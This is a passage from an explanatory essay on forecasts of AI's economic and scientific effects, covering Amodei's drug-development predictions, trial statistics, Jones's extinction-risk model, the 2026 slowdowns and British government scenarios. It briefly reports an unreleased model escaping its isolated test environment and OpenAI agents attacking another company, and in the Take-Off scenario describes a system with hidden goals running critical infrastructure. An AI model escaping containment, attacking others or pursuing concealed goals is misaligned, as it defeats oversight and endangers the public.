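Even if AI made major discoveries ten times as frequent, the effect on biology as a whole would depend on the rest of biologists' work. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of progress. If each half needs the other, as in the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5, biology moves only 1.8 times as fast, and a decade brings 18 years of progress. Amodei thinks everything else mostly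 follows from the major discoveries, which would make the overall gain close to tenfold.

He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are compatible because adding researchers can't shorten a two-year experiment, but with enough laboratories, a million AI researchers could run many such experiments at once and have all the results after two years.

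### What the century would contain

Amodei expects this much progress to let doctors prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and cure most genetic diseases and most mental illness. He also thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 percent or more, and that people could live twice as long. He warns that the details of these predictions will almost certainly prove wrong.

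The cancer figure goes beyond the trend he bases it on. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades. At that rate, they would be 64 percent lower after 50 years and 87 percent lower after 100, and a 95 percent fall would take 148 years. Medicine could improve faster than the trend, since some of the treatments he mentions, such as reprogramming a patient's own immune cells, are recent.

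The predicted doubling of the human lifespan has weaker support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75 years, and Amodei argues that doubling it again, to 150, would continue the trend. He acknowledges that the first rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Preventing those deaths is a different problem from keeping a 90-year-old alive for another 60 years. Nobody could confirm his prediction within the decade, because a 70-year-old who received an anti-ageing treatment at the start would be only 80 at the end.

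### How long a new drug takes

Suppose researchers need 5 years to find a promising drug and another 7 to test it and get it approved, or 12 years in all. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the first stage takes six months and the total falls to 7.5 years. Patients get the drug four and a half years sooner, which saves many of their lives. But the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast, and even instant discovery would still leave 7 years of testing and approval.

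The 5 years in the example are an assumption, but the 7 years of trials are close to the real figure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through the American or European regulatory process. If trials took 8 years, the total in the example would fall from 13 years to 8.5.

To make the whole 12-year process ten times as fast, researchers would have to finish the trials and get approval in about eight months. This nearly happened once, when regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Amodei cites this case in his 2024 essay and thinks two months would have been enough. He argues that most trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to show that it does more good than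 harm. A drug that plainly works would need a much smaller study.

### Do better drugs need shorter trials?

Statistics supports the part of this argument about size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual standard of proof, a simple trial with two equal groups needs roughly

Patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results normally vary. Doubling the benefit cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter.

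The table applies the formula to an invented trial that recruits 20 patients a month and follows the last of them for two years.

| Size of effect (d) | Patients in both groups | Time to recruit them | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 40 months | 24 months | 64 months |
| 0.4 | 200 | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 0.8 | 50 | 2.5 months | 24 months | 26.5 months |

The first doubling of the effect saves two and a half years. The second saves less than eight months, because by then almost all of the time is spent waiting for results. For some diseases, the wait could shrink too. If a drug makes tumours disappear within weeks, doctors can see that it works without waiting two years. But if healthy 60-year-olds take a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait until enough people in the comparison group fall ill, however good the drug is.

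Small trials also tend to miss rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000. In the 50-patient trial, 25 people take the drug, so the chance that any of them is injured is about 2 percent. About 3,000 people would have to take it for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. A patient with months to live may accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person has good reason not to.

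The COVID-19 vaccine trials enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers, so they aren't evidence that effective products need only small trials. Researchers could recruit that many people quickly during a pandemic, and the virus was spreading so fast that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon appeared. Trials for most other diseases would have neither advantage.

Amodei has since suggested ways for AI to replace some of the tests. AI models might predict whether a drug is toxic, which would avoid tests on several animal species, or pick the right dose so that a trial doesn't have to compare many. Researchers could build part of the comparison group from existing data instead of recruiting more volunteers. They could also rely on surrogate endpoints, early measurements (such as the level of a substance in the blood) that stand in for a later outcome. He wants regulators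 to decide now what evidence they would need to accept such methods, so that researchers can stop running unnecessary tests once the methods work.

Surrogate endpoints could save the most time in research on ageing, where the real outcome takes decades to observe, but they are also hardest to check there. Researchers must follow people for much of their lives to learn whether a substance in the blood predicts a longer life, and even if it does, a drug might change the substance without lengthening anyone's life. AI could find good candidates in health records that already span decades, but those records can't show how people respond to a new drug.

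### The first drug and the thousandth

AI could also increase the number of drugs that researchers develop at the same time, which could matter more for health overall than shortening the wait for any one drug.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 drug candidates enter trials every year and each stays for seven years, so 350 are in trials at any time. If AI raises the number of new candidates to 500 a year, hospitals and regulators need room for 3,500. If they still have room for only 350, then 450 candidates join a waiting list every year, and patients get new drugs no faster than before. Amodei fears something like this, and writes that without reform AI "will simply jam or overload" the system. If trials took half as long, the same hospitals could test 100 candidates a year instead of 50.

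AI could also help by choosing better drug candidates. If one in ten of the original 50 works, patients get five new drugs a year. If AI raised this to three in ten, patients would get 15 with no more trials. This may be the quickest way for AI to improve medicine, because it needs no new laws or hospitals.

Developing more drugs at once can't fully replace faster trials, because researchers learn from each generation of drugs how to make the next. At 12 years per drug, about eight generations fit in a century, but even at 7.5 years, only one fits in a decade. To fit eight into a decade, each would have to take 15 months, with six for discovery and nine for testing and approval. Every drug would then have to be tested and approved as fast as the COVID-19 vaccines were. Amodei argues that a few generations would be enough, since so many lines of research can run in parallel. Three in a decade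 would leave 40 months for each, which is ambitious but far less extreme.

Laboratories could therefore complete a century of biology in ten years while patients receive only a fraction of the resulting treatments. Even after approval, Ojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a new treatment has to get past insurers, hospitals and purchasing departments. Amodei is less worried about this stage, because medical products, unlike many other technologies, usually come into wide use once they exist.

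### The dates in Amodei's later essays

In October 2024, Amodei wrote that if powerful AI came early, all the medical advances he listed might happen within 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) says AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates, although he now states the prediction without mentioning that powerful AI has to arrive first.

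The early dates are hard to reconcile with the figure he gives for trials. If approval takes 7 years or more, a drug that reaches patients in September 2031 must have entered the process by September 2024, before he had published the first essay. One that reaches patients in 2036 would have to enter by 2029. Unless trials become much faster, most of the cures that reach patients by 2031 will have to be drugs that people discovered without powerful AI.

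Amodei's later essays attach more conditions to the good outcome. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes his 2024 essay as the dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks of AI. In September he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, arguing that even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He repeated this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) but still rejected a pause, partly because of the benefits he expects for medicine and the poor. Delaying powerful AI by two years would presumably also delay many of the cures, which he appears willing to accept.

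Amodei argues for AI's great potential in his 2024 essay, and readers can check most of the steps in his argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this potential rather than arguing for it, which is a fair description of how the 2026 essays on pacing begin.

### Mathematics, energy and poverty

Medicine is only one of the problems that people hope AI will solve, and others have different limits.

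| Problem | Main limit | What AI could shorten | What AI could do less about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking proofs | Finding proofs and checking them by computer | The time people need to understand a result |
| Medicine | Trials | Discovery, the choice of candidates, some tests | The time a disease or a side effect takes to appear |
| Energy | Construction and permits | Design, planning, paperwork | Building work and public consent |
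| Poverty | Institutions and politics | New vaccines, logistics, economic advice | Corruption, distrust and unwilling governments |

Mathematics is the field where problems come closest to being solvable by thinking alone, because a proof requires no lab experiments, clinical trials or building permits. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model had produced the result that OpenAI claimed in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the collection includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime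 numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Passing this check is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the manuscript describes. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. We should treat those results, and any part of the Navier–Stokes work that nobody has checked independently, as claims until other mathematicians confirm them.

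The size of the collection shows why checking is the main limit. At two weeks per manuscript, one mathematician would need about 30 years to check all 722. Computer-checked proofs can remove most of this delay. This gives mathematics an advantage over medicine, where no program can yet certify that a drug is safe. But solving a mathematical problem may change little outside mathematics. Engineers already design aircraft with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and a proof about the equations wouldn't by itself improve the aircraft.

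Design is often the shortest stage of an energy project. Suppose a power station needs two years of design, four years of permits and six years of construction. If AI made the design work ten times as fast, the project would take 10.2 years instead of 12. If AI also halved the time for permits, by preparing the documents and anticipating objections, the total would be 8.2 years, most of it construction. AI might save more time by designing smaller stations that a factory can make in large numbers, which would shorten construction.

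New designs also spread slowly because old power stations last a long time. If stations run for 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, even a perfect new design would make up a quarter of the total after ten years. Owners would switch sooner if new stations were so cheap that it paid to close a working one. Amodei hopes for something similar with climate change, where he thinks AI could make clean technology so much cheaper that many objections to it would disappear.

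He also observes that people usually accept a technology when each person can choose it alone, while the technologies that stall tend to need a collective political decision. A family can put solar panels on its roof even if the neighbours dislike them, but a nuclear power station needs the consent of a whole region. Engineers have known how to build nuclear power stations for about 70 years, so a lack of intelligence is not the main reason many countries have so few.

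Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies are complicated and corruption and weak institutions can defeat a good plan. He puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20 percent a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. If income per person grew at that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level today. If governments ignored the advice and only the technology spread, income per person would grow by 10 percent a year and reach about $5,200 after ten years.

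Even that would be extraordinary, because it would match the growth of the most successful East Asian economies in the late 20th century. Those countries grew fast because their governments made a few important decisions well, such as promoting exports. AI might give better advice than human economists, but a minister who profits from the current system has little reason to follow that advice.

AI could do more where an invention reduces the need for good institutions. Malaria has been hard to eliminate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it, which requires clinics that are always open and stocked. A single-dose vaccine would require much less from a poor country's health service. Mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through markets, without a government campaign or charity. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest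 countries within 5 to 10 years, though some people will refuse treatments they don't trust.

He sees no similar reason to expect AI to bring peace or democracy. In a conflict, unlike in the fight against disease, both sides can use AI, so their gains may cancel out.

### Whether intelligence is the scarce input

The economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised the possibility that real-world data and social obstacles limit progress so much that superhuman intelligence would add very little. Amodei takes the concern seriously, although he doubts that either of them fully believes it. Many biologists object more narrowly that AI can analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve bad data.

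He replies that the biologists think of AI as a tool for analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that also designs experiments, invents new measurement methods and directs people or robots in the laboratory. This answers the complaint about bad data well, because better experiments produce better data, but it is less convincing about the amount of data. If the world's laboratories can run a million experiments a month, a billion virtual biologists will still get only a million results a month. Better-chosen experiments would make those results more valuable, but further gains would require more laboratories, which take time and money to build.

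Some historical evidence supports the critics. As the previous section described, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that drug development and other fields have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. If intelligence were the only scarce input, we might expect the additional researchers to have sped up progress. Amodei could reply that exceptional scientists are scarce, and that hiring ten times as many average ones doesn't produce ten times as many people who would have recognized how CRISPR could be used. We can't tell from the past whether he is right, because nobody has ever increased the number of exceptional scientists tenfold.

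The first results from AI systems are hard to interpret too. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* then asked who deserved the credit. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

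If the group is right, Claude was working with knowledge that had taken people years to gather. Claude may still have saved time. Suppose the group would have needed one more year without Claude, and Claude did that part in a week. A five-year project would then have taken about four years, even though Claude did its part about 50 times as fast as the group would have. To know how much time Claude saved, we would need to know what the group had already worked out when it shared its findings, and how much laboratory work remained.

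## How disasters, slowdowns and politics change the outcome

We could rank most of the estimates so far by the amount of change they describe, but greater change wouldn't necessarily bring greater benefit. An AI system that can design vaccines might give every country cheap ones, make a fortune for the company that owns it, or help somebody design a disease. O'Neill and colleagues plotted world GDP per person up to 2050 for five futures from the literature, including one in which humans go extinct. That future and the fastest-growing one both assume AI far more capable than people, so we can't tell from capability alone which to expect.

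In the second of his essays on pacing, Amodei says he thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, which treats that chance as fixed. If he is right, anyone forecasting the effects of AI also has to forecast politics.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

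Chad Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached. It should continue as long as

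δ × v ≤ g

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the risk is 1 percent, another year of AI costs each person about $2,500 in expected loss of life and brings $4,000 in extra consumption, so the extra year is worthwhile. At 2 percent, the expected loss rises to about $5,000, which exceeds the gain, so society should never start using AI. Jones made up both risks for illustration.

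At a risk of 1 percent, society still has to decide when to stop, because v rises as people get richer. Someone with plenty to live on has more to lose by dying and less to gain from another raise. The two sides balance when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the number γ (gamma) in

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

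where u is a person's well-being in a year, c is their consumption, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. If γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a ceiling.

| γ | Years of AI growth before stopping | Consumption per person at the end | Total risk of extinction |
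|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $2.2 million | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | $63,000 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | $51,000 | 2% |

*Jones's results for a risk of 1 percent a year, starting from $40,000.*

A one-in-three chance of extinction looks like an absurd risk to take even for $2.2 million a year each, and Jones notes that economists mostly work with values of γ above 1. The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person already consumes. With γ at 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year has a v of only 2.5 and should accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year for the same growth. A poor country could therefore reasonably want to continue when a rich one wants to stop.

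### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts AI. If it survives, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 in one case, and becomes infinite immediately in another. He also considers cases where AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in each case.

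| If AI succeeds | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, same lifespan | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption, same lifespan | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, doubled lifespan | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or more, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because consumption already gives people nearly as much well-being as it can. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal, because society would be risking years of life to gain more years, and an extra year is worth about as much as each year people already have.

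As the previous section explained, new medicines may arrive slowly, and a doubled lifespan is one of Amodei's less well-supported predictions. In Jones's equations, a delay matters much less than the size of the gain. If γ is 2 and the death rate halves ten years after growth speeds up, the acceptable risk falls only from 29 to about 26 percent. If AI raised life expectancy from 100 to 111 years instead of to 200, the acceptable risk would be about 10 percent.

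Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. With infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no change in lifespan, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a version with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

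These high figures also depend on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. He leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it to reduce the danger.

We can add a delay to his second model. Suppose γ is 2, the risk is 10 percent, and success brings 10 percent growth and a doubled lifespan. Waiting two years does harm, mainly because about 1 percent of the population would die in that time whom the new medicine would have saved. But the delay is still worthwhile if developers learn enough during it to lower the risk from 10 percent to about 9 percent or less.

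### The slowdowns of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give developers an extra year or two, but his case depends on their spending that time on safety work. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models. His reasons for acting now were AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

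Under his three-step plan, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Mowshowitz complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised.

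In August, OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment (Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026)). Training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, stopped for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. After further security incidents in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026)). When OpenAI described the September pause in an essay on 30 November, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

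Anthropic announced its own delay the same day, moving the pretraining of its next flagship model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

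Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that might require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A fixed wait hardly matters while a new generation takes six months, but it would limit the pace of development if AI shortened that to a few weeks. A 90-day wait would allow a company at most about four generations of self-improvement a year.

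Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei hopes for. These totals assume that every wait delays progress by its full length, but people and older models would keep working during the waits.

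In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree largely about how hard the safety problem is, and no one has yet solved enough of it to say how long the rest will take.

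The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) opposes any coordinated limits. It notes that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 over fears that now look exaggerated. But a false alarm about a weak system is little evidence about the risks of a much stronger one. The article's warning about competition is more persuasive, because large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than new rivals can. Anthropic is one of those large companies, having raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November.

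A deliberate slowdown would be hard to recognise in economic statistics, because GDP growth in 2028 could look the same whether developers had held back, firms had been slow to adopt AI, or the technology had stopped improving. These cases would differ in how safe the later, more powerful systems were.

### Washington and Beijing

Company pledges bind only the companies that make them. The day after Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and a day later President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so companies can ignore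 it.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. The Frontier Act, introduced in July with sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which could help some of these bills. Trump could still veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

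The president refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both governments might be safer if both slowed down, yet each fears being the only one to do so. An agreement would therefore have to let each side check what the other was training. So far the two countries have agreed on talks and a hotline for reporting incidents, which may help build trust but don't limit AI development.

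### Tool AI and decentralised defence

Governments and companies could also choose to build a different kind of AI, rather than the same kind later. AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers from the non-profit Foresight Institute, explores two such choices. In the tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. Scientists would still get help with new drugs and materials, but people would decide what to do with the results.

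The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In this pathway, people speed up the development of technologies that protect them and that no single company or state controls. One example is a neighbourhood solar and battery system that sells services to the electricity grid in normal times and runs independently when the grid fails.

The obvious objection is that competition would make these futures unstable. If one company sells only tools while its rival sells agents that do whole jobs, many customers will choose the rival, and a government that fears losing a race will be reluctant to forbid such agents. Nearly all the experts Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred tool AI, at least in the near term, but their preference doesn't prevent companies or governments from choosing agents.

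The main reply is to have rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. Liability could have a similar effect, because developers who had to pay for harm caused by their carelessness would have less reason to release agents they couldn't control. A member of the Foresight project also told a sceptical commenter that the experts saw tool AI mostly as an interim step, and that society could develop more autonomous AI once it was better prepared. This makes agreement easier within one country, but it doesn't bind other countries.

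Decentralised defence depends less on agreement, because the owners of a battery system benefit whatever their rivals do. But the same commenter points out that batteries able to store several days of electricity are still far too expensive, and in the scenario itself, some communities can afford robust backup while poorer ones can't.

### Equal output and different lives

Even without a catastrophe, most people's lives could be very different in two countries with the same AI and the same GDP, depending on who owns the capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain why in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Everyone has one brain, so the ability to earn a wage is spread fairly widely, but a few people own most shares and even fewer own AI companies. If income shifts from wages to capital, inequality rises even if nobody's share of the capital changes.

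Suppose 100 people produce $8 million a year, or $80,000 each. They all earn the same wage, but ten of them own 90 percent of the capital, and the other 90 share the remaining 10 percent equally. The table shows the income of one of those 90 people. Its middle column uses roughly the labour share from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

| Policy | Workers receive 45% of income | Workers receive nothing |
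|---|---|---|
| No redistribution | $40,900 | $8,900 |
| 40% tax on capital income, shared equally | $56,500 | $37,300 |

Output is the same in all four cases. The example assumes that the tax doesn't discourage investment, which is optimistic because much of the growth in the earlier scenarios came from new capital.

Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do all essential work, computing hardware and robots will be the scarce inputs and their owners will receive nearly all income. A basic income funded by taxes on wages would then run out of money, so governments would have to tax capital or spread its ownership. In the example, a public fund that owned 40 percent of everyone's capital and paid equal dividends would give people the same income as the tax. The fund would have to acquire the capital first, but a later government could abolish the tax with one vote. Countries whose AI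 belongs to foreigners would find either policy harder, because much of the profit would go abroad before they could share it.

Labour rules could make a difference while people still have jobs. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work at a company with 100 employees who each earn $80,000. The company could dismiss 20 of them, or it could move everyone to a four-day week at $64,000. Output and the wage bill would be the same either way, but the shorter week would spread the lost pay across all 100 employees instead of leaving 20 with no wage. Ruan points out that work also gives people status, companionship and a structure for their time, so a benefit that replaced the lost wages wouldn't replace everything the 20 had lost.

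Governments can influence whether employers cut hours or jobs, for example by paying part of the wages workers lose when their hours are cut. They could also make dismissals more expensive, but some employers would then delay using AI, which would change output.

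## How governments and institutes build sets of AI scenarios

Capability, adoption, ownership and government policy can combine in more ways than planners can prepare for. Governments and research institutes therefore pick a few contrasting combinations and describe each as a scenario, usually without saying how likely it is. The Anthropic Institute calculated its three scenarios with an economic model, but most institutes rely on expert judgement, so they describe their scenarios more in words than in numbers.

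### From 32 combinations to five

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the second edition of a set of scenarios by the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government. The office made the first edition in 2023 and published it in April 2025. For that edition, its staff chose the five uncertainties they thought would matter most: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well governments cooperate. They gave each uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations.

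They then tested every outcome against every other and crossed out combinations that didn't make sense, a technique known as morphological analysis. Any two outcomes of different uncertainties appear together in eight of the 32 combinations, so deciding, for example, that people would never make heavy use of unsafe AI would eliminate eight futures at once. The analysts ended up with 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the project.

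The experts weren't choosing the five most likely futures, so a probable one could lose the vote because it resembled another on the list. A mistaken rule at the earlier stage could do more damage by excluding the future that actually happens. The rule in the example might do this, since people used early cars heavily even though they were dangerous.

For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing their workers. It now scores six uncertainties, each from 1 to 5. The office rewrote its earlier scenarios using new evidence instead of starting again from all 15,625 possible combinations of scores. It merged two of the scenarios and added a more hopeful one to balance risks and opportunities. It also sorted the resulting five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off.

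| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

*Scores from the text of each scenario. The office's charts differ from them by about a point in a few places.*

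A score of 1 is the lowest outcome the office considers plausible by 2030. Even at a capability score of 1, AI is much better than in 2026 and writes nearly all computer code.

### Slow progress and a take-off

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power and good data, and current designs reach their limits. AI outperforms experts at work that a computer can check, such as programming, but people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended problems. Employers give AI little freedom because of legal risks, unreliable results and public hostility. Firms adopt it about as slowly as they adopted electricity, the economy gains very little, and most of the jobs lost are junior.

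AI is no more capable in Open Frontier, but far more people have access to the best systems. A conflict in East Asia limits the supply of computing power, so firms turn to open-weight models, which need less of it and which anyone can download and run. Small businesses benefit, adoption is about as fast as it was for the internet, and China becomes the main supplier outside the United States and Europe. But users can easily remove the safeguards from downloaded models. Criminals and governments run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of an AI system. Open Frontier therefore scores lower for security than two scenarios in which AI is far more capable.

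Take-Off depends on a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The US government and the leading American companies control these systems together. China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety to stay in the race. The most advanced system acquired hidden goals during training and now runs critical infrastructure.

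This scenario includes a version of the compressed century, but its economic growth by 2030 reaches only the level of the post-war boom, which in Britain was about 3 percent a year. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, less capable AI raises US growth to 15.4 percent. The office doesn't publish a calculation to explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that its AI becomes this powerful only in 2029, which leaves firms about a year to use it.

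### The same AI with different effects on jobs

The descriptions of what AI can do in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are nearly identical. In both scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can finish projects that would take an experienced worker a month or longer. But people's working lives are very different in the two scenarios.

| In 2030 | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
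|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Several US companies | Two US companies |
| Role of people | They direct and check most AI work | AI completes whole projects, and people approve the biggest decisions |
| What most firms do | Produce more with the staff they have | Automate jobs that people can do remotely |
| Unemployment | Stable | As high as in a recession |
| Pay | Real wages grow as fast as in the 2000s | Many displaced workers accept lower pay |
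| Economy | A boom | Job losses and profits sent abroad cancel most of the expected growth |

Suppose AI lets each employee of a 100-person accounting firm do twice as much work. In Augmented Growth, the firm takes on twice as many clients and keeps all 100 people. In Transformation Economy, it keeps the same clients and lays off 50 people. Output per worker doubles in both scenarios. The office assumes that only half of displaced workers find new jobs, so 25 of the 50 remain unemployed and have less to spend.

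Korinek and colleagues left the resulting slump in demand out of the Anthropic Institute's model. The Government Office for Science includes the slump but has no calculation to show that it would cancel most of the gain. In Take-Off, even heavier job losses coincide with rapid growth, because wealthy owners spend and invest enough to keep demand high. Whether growth continues despite mass unemployment thus depends on what the owners of AI do with their profits and, for Britain, on whether they live there.

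The difference between the two scenarios comes from the cost of computing as well as employers' choices. In Augmented Growth, computing power is scarce, so firms have to decide where to use AI and still need people for the rest. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker is much cheaper than a human one. A government that wanted Augmented Growth couldn't get it just by persuading companies to keep people involved, because cheaper computing would weaken every employer's reason to agree.

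The word "boom" can also mislead. The office suggests that after Augmented Growth, the British economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s. That is 2.9 percent a year, which would be very welcome in Britain but is about a tenth of the rate people usually call explosive growth.

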